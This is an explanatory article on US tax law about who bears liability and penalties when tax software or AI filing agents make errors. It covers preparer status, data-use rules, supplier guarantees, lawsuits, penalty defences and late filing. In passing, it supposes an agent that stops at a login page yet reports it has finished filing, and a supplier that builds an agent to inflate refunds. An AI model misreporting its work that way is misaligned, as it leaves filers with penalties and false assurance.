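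There appears to be no reported case of the IRS penalising a software company under these rulings in more than 40 years. A company could have paid a penalty without it becoming public, because the IRS can impose one without going to court and must keep taxpayers' affairs confidential. But tax programs have had many errors in that time, and a serious dispute would probably have reached a court, since revenue rulings don't bind judges and a company with large sums at stake would have good reason to fight.

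The closest court decision is *In re Reynoso* (2007), a bankruptcy case in which a federal appeals court held that the seller of a web-based program was a "bankruptcy petition preparer", a status with its own statutory duties. Customers typed in their details, but the program determined where to put them, selected the legal exemptions and supplied the citations. The court's reasoning resembles the IRS's in 1985 and suggests that a judge might accept that a program's seller prepares the document.

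### Engines, tax agents and general-purpose agents

A conventional tax engine is the easiest product to classify, because people at the company write the rules and the same entries always give the same result. TurboTax's engine is very similar to X's program in this respect. Free products are harder to classify, because the regulation exempts anyone who prepares a return with "no explicit or implicit agreement for compensation". It is unclear whether this exemption covers Credit Karma Tax, which Intuit launched in October 2026 and which charges nothing for a federal return. Intuit could argue that its users have agreed to pay nothing. The IRS could answer that the definition requires pay without specifying who must provide it, and that free filing brings in customers for products that do make money.

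The supplier of a tax agent most clearly meets the definition of a preparer when it charges for the return and the agent completes all of it, including working out how the law applies. Two suppliers may be preparers of the same return. Suppose one company's agent fills in a return on another company's tax website. If the agent wrongly classified a laptop as a business expense, that would be the agent supplier's determination, while a wrong depreciation formula on the website would be the website owner's. Revenue Ruling 85-187 divides responsibility between a practitioner and a computer service in much the same way.

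General-purpose agents are much harder to classify. A filer might pay $20 a month for an agent, use it for 40 jobs in April, and have it complete a tax return as one of them. The farmers' ruling supports the IRS, because the association's standard fee counted as pay for the Schedule F even though it also covered other things. But the association marketed a system that produced tax forms, while the developer of a general-purpose agent sells help with almost anything and may not know that the filer has used it for tax. If the fee is spread evenly across the 40 jobs, the developer earned 50 cents from the return, and the minimum penalty for an unreasonable position would be $1,000.

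The "substantial portion" test is also hard to apply to a developer. It depends on whether the person knows, or reasonably should know, that an item accounts for a substantial part of the tax on the return. An agent processing the whole return has that information, but nobody at the developer does, and the regulation has no rule for treating information a program processes as its developer's knowledge. The regulation also disregards advice that took less than 5% of a person's time on the position, a measure that means little for a program that answers in seconds.

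The $10,000 exemption for nonsigning preparers would often cover the developer when a question involves a small amount. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* reports that a chatbot wrongly told one taxpayer not to bother reporting cryptocurrency income under $3,000. The chatbot's developer would owe nothing for that advice, even if it otherwise counted as a preparer. The exemption would not cover a supplier whose agent completes the entire return, unless the return itself involves only small amounts.

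A disclaimer probably makes little difference to whether a company counts as a tax return preparer. The legal chief of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has written that "This/Grok is not tax advice", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Congress can build off Trump's AI framework this tax season*. But in 1985 the IRS looked at what the program did, and a warning on the box could hardly have changed the result. Tax lawyers have not settled the point for AI. Winthrop's *You May Be a Return Preparer* announces an American Bar Association panel that plans to discuss whether an AI provider merely processes information or makes a substantive determination.

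The preparer rules are consistent with the rule that a program is its user's instrument. The instrument rule determines who counts as having filed the return, while the preparer rules concern who supplied the tax judgement in it. A filer can adopt a return as their own even if someone else prepared it, as most accountants' clients do.

### The duties of e-file providers

Only companies that the IRS has approved may send it electronic returns. They include the electronic return originators and transmitters described earlier, along with software developers and online providers, which let people file from home. Publication 1345, the IRS's handbook for these companies, sets out their duties. Applicants generally have to pass a suitability check, which can cover their own tax compliance and criminal records. The IRS can reprimand, suspend or expel a provider that breaks the rules.

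A developer must run its software through the IRS's test cases before each filing season. The tests mainly check that returns arrive in the right format, with few arithmetic errors, and that the IRS can process them. A developer must also promptly correct any fault that causes the IRS to reject returns. X's depreciation error would not have caused a rejection, so a company could meet both requirements and still sell a program that misapplies the law. Online providers also have security duties, such as regularly scanning for weaknesses and promptly reporting data breaches.

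Approval as an e-file provider does not make a company a preparer. In its older manual, the IRS accepted that a transmitter that gives only mechanical help is not a preparer, but that an originator may be. Under Publication 1345, a provider becomes a preparer if it makes substantive changes to the return instead of having the taxpayer make them, and this includes changes made by a developer's software. Fixing a misspelling, a transposed figure or a misplaced entry counts as mechanical help.

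The handbook also requires a new signature if, after the filer has signed, total income changes by more than $50, or the tax, the refund or the balance due changes by more than $14. These limits give some idea of which later corrections the IRS regards as trivial. An agent could correct a mistyped postcode within these limits, but adding another $400 of deductions would exceed them.

These duties may not apply to the supplier of a browser agent. When an agent uses an approved provider's website for the filer, the provider transmits the return. The agent's supplier sends nothing to the IRS, so it may never apply for approval or undergo a suitability check. To the IRS, a return that the agent typed would look much like one that the filer typed.

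### What suppliers may do with return data

The rules against misusing tax return information, in sections 7216 and 6713 of the Code, clearly cover software companies. Taylor (2023), in *When Is Consent Enough?*, explains that these rules define a preparer more broadly than the rest of the Code does, to include anyone in the business of preparing returns or providing auxiliary services, whether or not they charge a fee. The regulation's examples include companies that sell tax software to the public and brokerage firms that give customers free access to their own programs.

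The civil penalty is $250 for each violation, up to $10,000 a year. A knowing or reckless violation can bring up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. The civil penalty and the criminal fine are both higher if the violation is connected with identity theft. These amounts are negligible for a large supplier, so the threat of prosecution matters more.

The protected information includes nearly everything the filer provides for the return, even the details given when registering the software. It also includes worksheets the preparer generates and, as a rule, statistics compiled from many returns, even if the statistics are anonymous. Training a model on customers' returns is therefore a "use" that generally needs consent. Taylor argues that building such a model would require repeated disclosures and uses, sometimes involving new parties, and that a single consent form could hardly cover them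 all in advance.

A filer's consent to the disclosure or use of their data must be voluntary, in writing and given in advance. The form has to name the recipients, describe the information and state the purpose, and the filer must sign a separate form for each kind of consent. Consent lasts a year unless the form gives another period. If a filer refuses to let the supplier use the data to sell products unrelated to tax preparation, the supplier may not make a similar request again. A line buried in the terms of service would not meet these requirements.

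A supplier that sends a filer's wage statement to another company's model is disclosing it. Preparers may share data with one another without consent for some purposes, but the regulation requires consent when the recipient makes substantive determinations, which it describes as analysing, interpreting or applying the law. A supplier might therefore need consent to have an outside model decide whether an expense is deductible, but not to have it read the numbers off a form. Taylor suggests that using a model under the preparer's sole control may not involve disclosure, much like using a firm's private cloud storage.

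The restrictions bind preparers, not filers, so people who paste their own wage statements into a chatbot break no rule. Section 7216 covers the chatbot's developer only if it is in the business of preparing returns or helping those who do. Services only incidentally related to tax preparation don't count. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can reasonably argue that the section doesn't cover it, but that argument is weaker if it advertises a tax feature. Even against established suppliers, enforcement has been modest. Taylor notes that TaxAct, TaxSlayer and H&R Block faced criticism in 2023 over alleged disclosures of customer data to Google and Meta, and that many in the industry called this accepted practice.

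### What the guarantees pay

Most tax software comes with an accuracy guarantee. Intuit's *Tax Return Lifetime Guarantee* commits the company to paying any penalty and interest a customer owes because of "a TurboTax calculation error". FreeTaxUSA's *Accuracy Guarantee* covers wrong formulas and calculations. H&R Block's *Our Guarantees* covers errors made by the tax software of Block Advisors, its small-business brand.

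| Supplier | What it pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intuit (TurboTax) | Penalties and interest from a calculation error | Covers the seven-year life of the return |
| FreeTaxUSA | Penalties and interest from a wrong formula or calculation | Notice within 45 days of the charge; no user errors |
| H&R Block (Block Advisors software) | Penalties and interest from a software error | $10,000 maximum; no errors from incomplete information or unsupported positions |

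Suppose a wrong formula understates a filer's tax by $10,000 and the IRS adds a 20% penalty. The supplier would pay the $2,000 penalty and the interest, and the filer would pay the $10,000. If the formula made the filer pay too much, there would be no penalty to reimburse. Intuit separately promises money back to customers who get a larger refund by another method, but the filer would have to correct the return to recover the overpaid tax.

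FreeTaxUSA's guarantee would clearly have covered A's depreciation error in 1983, but it is much less likely to cover a mistake by an AI assistant. Suppose an assistant tells a filer that a family holiday is a business trip, and the filer enters the cost as a business expense. The software adds up the deductions correctly, but the trip is misclassified, and both FreeTaxUSA and H&R Block exclude errors that come from what the user supplied.

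In its terms of service for TurboTax Online, Intuit (2026) warns that its "Digital Assistants", which include agents and chatbots, may produce inaccurate output and may carry out operations on the user's behalf. The terms make the user "solely responsible for actions or omissions" that result from using them. Intuit could cite this clause against a customer whose assistant gave a wrong answer, and perhaps against one whose agent changed an entry. The customer would reply that the calculation guarantee is more specific than this clause. That argument should succeed if the arithmetic was wrong, but probably not otherwise.

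Intuit promises to pay penalties and interest caused by a human TurboTax expert's error, whether the expert gave advice on one topic, reviewed a section or signed the return, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contract terms. A customer who asks an expert whether a holiday is deductible is therefore covered if the answer is wrong, but apparently not if the wrong answer comes from the AI assistant, which the customer may reach through the same screen.

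H&R Block's *Software License Agreement* provides that the user "will be the preparer" of any return filed with its products. This may help H&R Block resist a customer's claim, but it can't settle whether the company is a preparer under the tax code, because a private contract doesn't bind the IRS.

When one company's agent types a wrong figure into another company's tax website, the website's owner will probably treat the figure as the customer's own entry. The customer would then have to seek compensation from the agent's supplier, whose terms may promise none. General-purpose AI companies usually cap their liability at a low amount. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's consumer terms capped it at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. A customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, about an eighth of the $2,000 penalty.

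Businesses that buy specialist products can face larger losses. Ryan Costello, a former congressman who now runs a consulting firm, complains in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026) that companies selling AI tools for complex claims, such as the research credit, pass the liability to their clients. He names no supplier and cites no contract, but the terms of the consumer products fit his complaint fairly well.

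### Suing the supplier

A filer whose loss falls outside the guarantee would have to sue. The usual claim against a human accountant is malpractice. The client must show that the accountant owed a professional duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent accountant and caused a loss. Penalties and the cost of correcting the mistake count as losses. The tax itself normally does not, because the client owed it anyway, but it can count if the mistake created it, for instance if the accountant missed the deadline for a choice that would have lowered the bill. Courts disagree about interest, because the client had the use of the money in the meantime.

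Software companies have largely stayed outside malpractice law. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a tort of "computer malpractice" for a business whose computer system had failed. It saw no reason to hold computer sellers to a higher standard just because their work was technical. The case for malpractice liability is stronger for an AI filing agent than for an accounting machine, because the agent gives individual advice of the kind accountants give. But a court would have to decide that a company can owe a professional's duty even if no professional does the work, and suppliers commonly state in their terms that they do not give tax advice.

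The economic loss rule limits claims for ordinary negligence. Someone who suffers only financial harm from a faulty product or a badly performed contract generally has to rely on the contract. The rule is meant to stop tort law from overriding the parties' agreed division of risk. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), rejecting a borrower's negligence claim over the handling of a mortgage. Courts commonly make an exception for professionals such as accountants and lawyers, so a filer may have a negligence claim if the agent's supplier counts as something like an accountant. If the supplier is instead a seller of software, the filer probably has to rely on the contract.

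The contract will usually limit the damages, and courts have enforced such limits even when the loss was large. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used a program with a known bug and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence term that barred recovery of that loss. A consumer may do somewhat better, because judges can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. California also does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful wrongdoing, but an honest mistake by an AI agent is neither of these.

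Many suppliers also require customers to bring disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. Few lawyers will take a case over a $2,000 penalty, and this requirement prevents thousands of filers with the same penalty from joining in a class action. In 2020, a federal appeals court enforced Intuit's arbitration clause against customers who said the company had steered them away from free filing. More than 100,000 customers then brought individual arbitration claims, which can cost a company a great deal in fees before any claim is decided. A model error that affected all of a company's customers could produce the same response. Arbitrators' decisions are generally private and set no precedent, which is one reason to expect little case law on AI tax errors even if there are many disputes.

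### New laws in California and Europe

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. For example, a supplier sued because its agent invented a tax deduction could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 keeps the other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It doesn't create a right to sue, so the filer still has to overcome the economic loss rule and the terms of service. It probably doesn't affect Intuit's "solely responsible" clause, because that clause rests on the customer's agreement rather than the agent's autonomy. The Act also applies to users. If a business owner's agent sends a partner false figures and the partner sues, the owner cannot blame the agent. The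 Act doesn't govern federal tax penalties, which have their own defences.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive may seem more promising for filers. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

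However, the directive does not cover purely financial loss, which, according to its recitals, should not by itself trigger liability. It covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A German filer whose agent misreads a receipt and causes a €2,000 penalty would have no claim under the directive. If the same agent deleted the filer's family photographs while tidying the tax folder, the filer could claim the cost of restoring them.

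National law still governs the penalty, and EU consumer rules may invalidate an unfair exclusion clause. The filer would normally have to prove a breach of contract or fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

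## When is a filer excused from penalties for another's mistake?

A supplier's guarantee or a lawsuit often won't cover the filer's full loss, so it matters whether the IRS can charge a penalty at all. That depends on the kind of mistake. A filer who followed a competent accountant's bad advice about a deduction has a fair chance of avoiding the penalty for an inaccurate return. If the same accountant forgot to send the return, the filer will nearly always owe the penalty for filing late. Filers who blamed software have rarely avoided either penalty.

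### The 20% penalty and the defence

Section 6662 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes the 20% accuracy-related penalty only for certain faults. The two that matter most to ordinary filers are negligence and a substantial understatement of tax. Negligence means failing to make a reasonable attempt to follow the tax law, which includes failing to keep adequate records, and it has no minimum amount. An understatement is substantial, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams, if it is more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater.

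Suppose a filer's correct tax is $30,000. If the return shows $26,000, the $4,000 gap is below the threshold, so the IRS has to show negligence to impose the penalty. If the return shows $24,000, the $6,000 gap is enough by itself to trigger the penalty, which is $1,200 unless the filer has a defence.

The usual defence is reasonable cause and good faith, under section 6664(c). The IRS must first produce evidence that a penalty is appropriate, and the filer must then prove the defence. According to The Tax Adviser's *Avoiding an accuracy-related penalty through the reasonable-cause exception* (2018), the most important factor is how hard the filer tried to work out the correct tax. Judges also consider how clear the law was, whether the filer kept records, and whether the mistake was an isolated slip in arithmetic or copying. They expect less of an inexperienced filer, but may also think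 that such a filer should have asked for help.

The IRS wins about 80% of the penalty cases that reach a judgment, according to National Taxpayer Advocate figures cited in The Tax Adviser. Filers who said they had relied on a tax professional won more than 30% of their cases. Part of that difference may arise because people who can afford an adviser may also keep better records and hire a lawyer for the trial.

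### Filers who blamed their software

Filers have been blaming tax software in the Tax Court since at least 2000. In *Bunney v. Commissioner*, decided that year, the filer had conceded several errors. The court responded that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it", a phrase that judges still quote.

In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), the Tax Court upheld 20% penalties against a couple for errors in their 2004 and 2005 joint returns, which Ms Lam had prepared with TurboTax. She had deducted share-trading losses alongside the expenses of her real-estate business, although the law treated them as capital losses, and had also deducted losses on a rental property where her father lived rent-free. At trial she compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had blamed TurboTax for errors on his own returns. The judge accepted that the couple's errors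 were honest but upheld the penalties because they had not consulted a professional or looked up the instructions on the IRS website. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense," Says Reliance on TurboTax Does Not Excuse* (2010) reprints the court's response.

In *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), two people who had bought a property together each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time homebuyers. The credit excluded anyone who had owned a main home in the previous three years, and they had sold theirs about six weeks too late to qualify. Each lost the credit and owed a $1,600 penalty. They blamed TurboTax, but they gave the court neither the program's instructions nor the answers they had entered. The U.S. Tax Court found no evidence of a "programming flaw or instructional error" and thought one unlikely.

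In *Bartlett v. Comm'r* (2012), a retiree had withdrawn $221,398 from her pension but reported only $119,400 of it as taxable. This understated her tax by $43,668, far above the 10% threshold for a penalty (about $8,829), and the penalty was $8,734. She had run TurboTax's audit check and believed it would catch any mistakes. The U.S. Tax Court found that the mistakes were hers, not the program's, because she had entered some of the figures incorrectly.

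Barry Bulakites argued in 2017 that TurboTax had lured him into some of his deductions. His separation agreement required him to pay his former wife $24,000 a year. He paid her much more because he thought it was right, then deducted about $70,000 for 2011 and $66,000 for 2012 as alimony. He also put $185,673 on the wrong line of the 2011 return, by his own account, and left out the statement needed to support it. The court believed he had meant well by his former wife, but it limited the alimony deduction to $24,000 a year and upheld the penalties for both years, as Mitchell Williams reports.

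Procedurally Taxing describes *Busch v. Commissioner* (2022), in which a couple had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest. Their software did not accept cents, so when they typed in the figure, it dropped the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125. The Busches agreed to pay the extra tax but asked the court to excuse an honest mistake. The judge said that such mistakes happen and do not always deserve a penalty, but that the couple's real mistake was filing the return without reading it. He said a quick glance would have caught the error, since the figure was two columns wider than anything around it.

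### The filers who were excused

*No More Laughing At TurboTax Defense* (Wood, 2011) describes a similar mistake for which the Tax Court did cancel the penalty. Olsen, a government patent attorney, received interest from a trust. The trust reported it on a Schedule K-1, a form he had never dealt with, so he bought a more advanced version of his tax software. He then made a data-entry error that kept the interest from appearing correctly on his return. The court found him credible and treated the error as an isolated mistake.

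Olsen and the Busches each mistyped one item. But Olsen had made some effort to get it right, and a missing sum is harder to notice on a finished return than a $2 million deduction. Neither case binds later courts, because both went through the Tax Court's simplified procedure for small disputes. Still, the two cases are fairly consistent, with the penalty depending on whether a reasonable person reading the return would have seen the problem.

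Unclear law can also excuse a TurboTax user. The Simonsens sold their home for less than they owed on it, and their bank forgave the rest. They treated the sale and the forgiven debt as separate transactions and claimed a large loss. The Tax Court disagreed but imposed no penalty. There were no regulations on the point and few cases, the tax forms they had received suggested their reading, and the IRS's instructions were consistent with it. Christina Simonsen, who prepared the return, was an attorney but not a tax specialist. The Galloways, by contrast, claimed a college credit for a fifth year and said a program's instructions had confused them. The court upheld their penalty because the statute plainly allows only four years.

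The same distinction applies to AI agents because it depends on how clear the law is, not on the software. If an agent wrongly answers a question that has puzzled judges, the filer can use the Simonsens' defence, and the agent's role hardly matters. If the agent misstates a plain rule, such as the four-year limit, the filer is in the Galloways' position and needs another excuse.

### Has any court dealt with a proven program fault?

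In most of these cases, the court found that the user had made the error or that nobody had shown otherwise. No reported decision appears to settle whether a filer is excused after entering everything correctly and proving that the program made the error. Wood thinks Olsen's argument would have been even stronger on those facts, and Mitchell Williams treats a programming flaw or a specific instructional error as a possible exception. The opinion in *Morales* leaves that exception open but does not adopt it.

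With the outdated depreciation formula in the IRS's 1985 ruling, even a careful reader of the return would have seen a plausible deduction on the right line. It is hard to see what more an ordinary filer should have done, and a court would probably excuse the penalty. The IRS could reply that the law was settled and its instructions were free to read, but that standard would be harsh on filers who bought the product to avoid reading those instructions.

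A dispute over a software error may never reach court, because the supplier usually pays the penalty under its guarantee if a formula in the program was wrong. A filer who does go to court must show what the program asked, what they answered and what the program did next, and the filers in *Morales* could show none of this.

An AI filing agent could make the proof easier, because it can save a log of every document it read and every figure it typed. The filer needs to keep that log at the time of filing, because rerunning the agent later may not reproduce it. An audit may happen as late as three years after filing, when the supplier may have replaced the model, and even the same model may give a different answer when run again.

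An agent also makes it harder to tell the user's mistakes from the program's. If it reads a $1,200 receipt as $12,000 and types the larger figure into a tax website, the filer has entered nothing, and the website has calculated correctly. The law generally treats a program as its user's instrument, so the IRS could call the misreading the filer's own input error. The filer could answer that the agent is tax software and that a misread receipt is a flaw in it. *Busch* suggests that whether the error is called the filer's or the software's will often matter less than whether a review of the return would have revealed it. A filer who spent $1,200 on a laptop should notice a $12,000 laptop on the return, but most filers would not notice a depreciation figure that was 5% too high.

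Having a second program review a filing may not excuse the filer from penalties. In *Bartlett*, the filer's trust in an automated audit check did not help her. A court might give more weight to an agent that compares each entry with the source documents, but the judge in *Busch* placed the duty to review on the taxpayer, and nothing in the opinion suggests that a clean report from software would satisfy that duty.

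### Relying on a human adviser

People who relied on a professional have a better-developed defence. Courts use a three-part test from *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner*, a Tax Court case from 2000. The filer must prove that:

1. the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance;
2. the filer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information;
3. the filer actually relied, in good faith, on the adviser's judgment.

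Filers do not have to hire the best expert available. A Greek mining company failed to report a gain on its stake in an American partnership after taking advice from a man who was both a lawyer and an accountant, with 40 years of experience. The IRS argued that the company should have hired a specialist in international tax. The court found his credentials good enough and excused the company from the penalty, The Tax Adviser reports.

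The defence still works for specialised advice. In *George*, a 2026 case about the research tax credit, the Tax Court accepted that the filers had reasonable cause because they relied on alliantgroup, a large firm that sells advice on the credit, according to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026). But merely naming an adviser is not enough. In *Ataya* (2025), the court upheld penalties for unreported dividends and disallowed deductions, and Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* presents it as a case of insufficient reliance on a professional.

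The first part of the test is the hardest for an AI agent to meet, because the agent has no licence or professional standing and the Treasury regulation defines advice as the analysis or conclusion of a person other than the taxpayer. A filer could argue that the relevant person is the supplier, since the IRS held in 1985 that a software company can be the preparer of a return. Good results on tax problems would help to show that the supplier's advice was competent, but suppliers usually disclaim giving tax advice, which would weaken the filer's argument.

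If a qualified accountant reviews the agent's draft, the filer can cite reliance on the accountant as a defence against penalties. TurboTax's guarantees cover wrong answers from a human expert but apparently not from its AI assistant, and the penalty defence may likewise cover reliance on a human expert but not on an AI assistant.

The second part may be easier to prove with an agent than with an accountant, because the agent's log would show what the filer provided. In one case, a couple named Smiling won on their legal fees because they had given their accountant the cancelled cheques, but lost on another expense because there was no credible evidence that they had given him records for it. A filer who never mentioned a cash job to the agent would fail this part, as they would with an accountant. It is less clear what happens when the agent has access to a whole folder and overlooks a file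 in it, but the filer did provide the information and should be able to say so.

The third part, good faith, depends on whether the advice looked too good to be true. The outcome can be unpredictable. Burke's lawyers relabelled his investment in a scuba-diving business as loans after he had made it, and the court said a sophisticated businessman should have noticed the warning signs. But Tucker, who ran a large asset-management company, was excused after following a major accounting firm into a tax strategy that failed. He had repeatedly told the firm that he did not want a transaction that would attract the IRS's attention.

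A warning that an AI agent may be wrong gives the filer no reason to doubt any particular answer if it appears under every one, though the IRS could call it a red flag that the filer clicked past. A log showing that the filer asked the same question four times and used the only favourable answer would be more damaging, and would probably defeat the defence. Courts also reject reliance on an adviser who has a stake in the transaction, and the IRS could try to extend that rule to a supplier that charges a percentage of the refund.

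Reasonable cause is broader than the *Neonatology* test. According to Freeman Law's summary of *Janangelo*, the Tax Court held a husband liable for civil fraud on four years of joint returns but excused his wife from the accuracy-related penalties because she had relied on him to prepare them. A court could in principle find it similarly reasonable to rely on a well-tested program. The comparison is limited, because the IRS could still collect a penalty from Mr Janangelo but could not collect one from a program.

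The Taxpayer Advocate Service has said that relying on AI tax advice is unlikely to count as reasonable if no tax professional has vetted it, according to Wood (2026), in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*. That view does not bind a judge, and no court appears to have ruled on the point yet. The Tax Court's AI dispute in *Clinco* (2026) concerned invented citations in a legal argument, as Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* explains, rather than whether a filer could trust a chatbot's advice.

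### The case for a clearer software defence

*The TurboTax Defense* (Mock and Shurtz, 2014) argues that the courts have missed an opportunity to explain when reliance on software is justified. It recommends that the Treasury issue detailed guidelines or regulations on when an individual can use this defence. It also calls for a critical look at the informal partnership between the IRS and the software companies, and for the two to work together to make the programs fairer and more effective. Its most ambitious suggestion is that the IRS consider offering to calculate people's tax itself, which would leave many filers with no need for the defence.

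The case for a written rule has become stronger since 2014. Filers then had to choose the entry on a form themselves, so a court could fairly attribute the choice to them. An AI agent may now make that choice and explain it as an accountant would. Millions of people could use such a product before a judge decides whether they may rely on it, and decisions like *Olsen* and *Busch* offer little guidance because those decisions set no precedent.

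A generous rule would give filers a reason not to check their returns. If using approved software excused every error, the Busches would have paid no penalty on a $2 million deduction. A narrower rule could excuse a filer who gave the program complete and accurate documents, read the finished return, and missed an error that an ordinary reader would not have seen. That rule would fit most of the decided cases, but some errors would bring no penalty for anyone unless the IRS revived its 1985 position and pursued the software supplier as a preparer.

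### Late returns

The penalty for filing late has its own, much narrower defence. The penalty is 5% of the tax due for each month or part of a month the return is late, up to 25% (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2022). On $10,000 of unpaid tax, a return that is two months and one day late costs $1,500. The filer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and no wilful neglect. Reasonable cause here means the filer used ordinary business care and still could not file on time.

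In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor gave his lawyer all the records needed for an estate tax return and called several times to ask about progress. The lawyer missed the deadline because he had not put it in his calendar. The Supreme Court held that relying on an agent to file is not reasonable cause for filing late, because the duty to file on time stays with the taxpayer. The Court accepted that events outside the taxpayer's control, such as illness or postal delays, could excuse a late filing.

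The difference from the accuracy-related penalty makes some sense, because a client who hires an accountant to interpret the law usually cannot check the answer, while anyone can look up a deadline and ask whether the return was filed. The rule is harder to justify for electronic filing because, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service points out, a rejection notice generally goes through the software company to the preparer, not to the taxpayer.

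This happened to the couple in the Fifth Circuit's *Christopher Haynes, et al v. USA* (2019). Their accountant sent their return through a software company on October 17, 2011, the deadline, and told Mr Haynes that it had been filed. The IRS rejected it because Ms Haynes's Social Security number was on the line for an employer's number. For unknown reasons, no rejection notice reached the accountant or the couple. They learned of the problem ten months later, when the IRS wrote that the return was overdue.

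The lower court had ruled for the government under *Boyle*. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether *Boyle* covers electronic filing. It reasoned that an accountant's carelessness counts against the client, so the accountant's care should count in the client's favour. A jury could find that the accountant acted reasonably in assuming that silence meant acceptance. The decision is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

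This reasoning would be awkward to apply to an AI agent because the law does not regard a program as an agent, so a program has no diligence to credit to the filer. A court would instead have to ask whether the filer used the program carefully. A filer whose AI agent reported a successful filing, and who had no reason to doubt it, could argue that they did what the Hayneses did. If the return was rejected but met the *Beard* test, the filer may have a second argument, because the Tax Court in *Fowler* treated a rejected return as filed when deciding how long the IRS had to assess tax.

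The Eleventh Circuit was stricter in *Wayne Lee v. United States* (2023). Lee, a surgeon in Florida, hired an accountant to prepare and file his returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Each year he reviewed the return and signed Form 8879, which authorised the accountant to send it. The accountant never sent any of them. Lee said the firm's software could not handle such complex returns and that nobody told him. The IRS had the wrong address for him, so he received no letters. He learned that the returns had not been filed when an IRS agent came to his office in December 2018.

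Lee's late-filing and late-payment penalties came to more than $70,000. He also lost a $288,409 overpayment of his 2014 tax, which he had chosen to put towards the next year's bill, because he filed after the deadline for claiming the credit.

Lee argued that he had nothing more to do after signing Form 8879. The court answered that authorising someone to file is not the same as filing, and that he could have asked the accountant or the IRS whether the returns had arrived. Lee also argued that IRS rules made the preparer responsible for filing electronically. The court said those rules did not remove Lee's own duty to file, and that he could have posted a paper return. The accountant might owe Lee compensation, and the two had settled, but that did not affect what Lee owed the IRS.

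Judge Barbara Lagoa agreed that *Boyle* required this result but wrote separately to warn taxpayers about it. She doubted that most people know they remain responsible after signing the form, and said it is unclear whether *Boyle* would excuse a client whose accountant had lied about filing. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) objects that the rule penalises people for filing electronically, which Congress told the IRS to encourage. A taxpayer can reduce the risk of a penalty by insisting on a paper return.

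Relying on software, like relying on an accountant, does not excuse a late filing. The court in *Lee* cited *All Stacked Up Masonry v. United States* (2020), in which the Court of Federal Claims held that relying on tax software was not reasonable cause for filing late. A filer whose agent crashes on April 15, or stops at a login page and reports that it has finished, should therefore expect to pay the penalty. Filers can protect themselves by checking with the IRS that it has accepted the return. An agent could check every day until the acceptance arrives, though *Lee* suggests that the filer should look at the result.

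### Fraud by the preparer

A dishonest preparer can leave the filer open to further tax assessments for decades. The IRS usually has three years to assess more tax, but Section 6501(c)(1) removes that limit for a false or fraudulent return filed "with the intent to evade tax", without specifying whose intent counts.

The Tax Court held in *Allen v. Commissioner* (2007) that the preparer's intent is enough, even if the filer knew nothing. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *BASR Partnership v. United States* (2015) and required intent by the taxpayer. The Third Circuit sided with the Tax Court in *Murrin v. Commissioner* (2025), which widened the split, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supreme Court Petitioned to Resolve Deep Circuit Split on Third-Party Fraud*.

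Stephanie Murrin filed her returns for 1993 to 1999 on time, but her preparer, Howell, had put fraudulent entries in them. The IRS did not find out until long after the usual three-year limit for assessing tax had passed. In 2019 it sent her a notice that included accuracy-related penalties for every year, Parker Tax Publishing reports. With interest, she owes $328,000.

Murrin's lawyers argued that an innocent person cannot defend a return after 20 years, when records and witnesses are gone. The government replied that fraud takes longer to uncover no matter who commits it, and that the statute does not limit the exception to the taxpayer's own fraud. The Third Circuit sympathised with Murrin but said it had to follow the statute's wording. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Supreme Court lets stand IRS power to assess tax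 anytime for preparer fraud*.

Both rules still apply, because the Supreme Court's refusal does not mean that it agrees with the Third Circuit. In the Tax Court, where filers can dispute a bill before paying it, the preparer's fraud generally keeps the period open. The Court of Federal Claims follows *BASR*, but filers must pay the bill before suing there for a refund, so whether an innocent filer is safe after three years can depend on whether they can afford to pay first.

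An AI agent that invents a deduction has no intent to evade tax in the sense the statute requires. If nobody at the supplier meant to cheat either, section 6501(c)(1) should not apply, and the filer would be better off than Murrin was. But if the supplier's staff deliberately built the agent to inflate refunds, their intent could be enough under *Murrin*. The IRS could also argue that a return full of invented figures fails the *Beard* test, so the three-year period never begins.

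### Wrong answers from the IRS

Filers who ask the IRS for help do not always get the right answer. In 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, sent staff to IRS walk-in centres with one of three common tax questions. They received full assistance on 61 visits and a wrong answer on 28 of those, or 46%, according to TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026). Twenty of the wrong answers were to one question, about recovering a share of a joint refund that had gone towards a spouse's old tax debt. TIGTA chose the centres partly for convenience, so the figure is not a national estimate.

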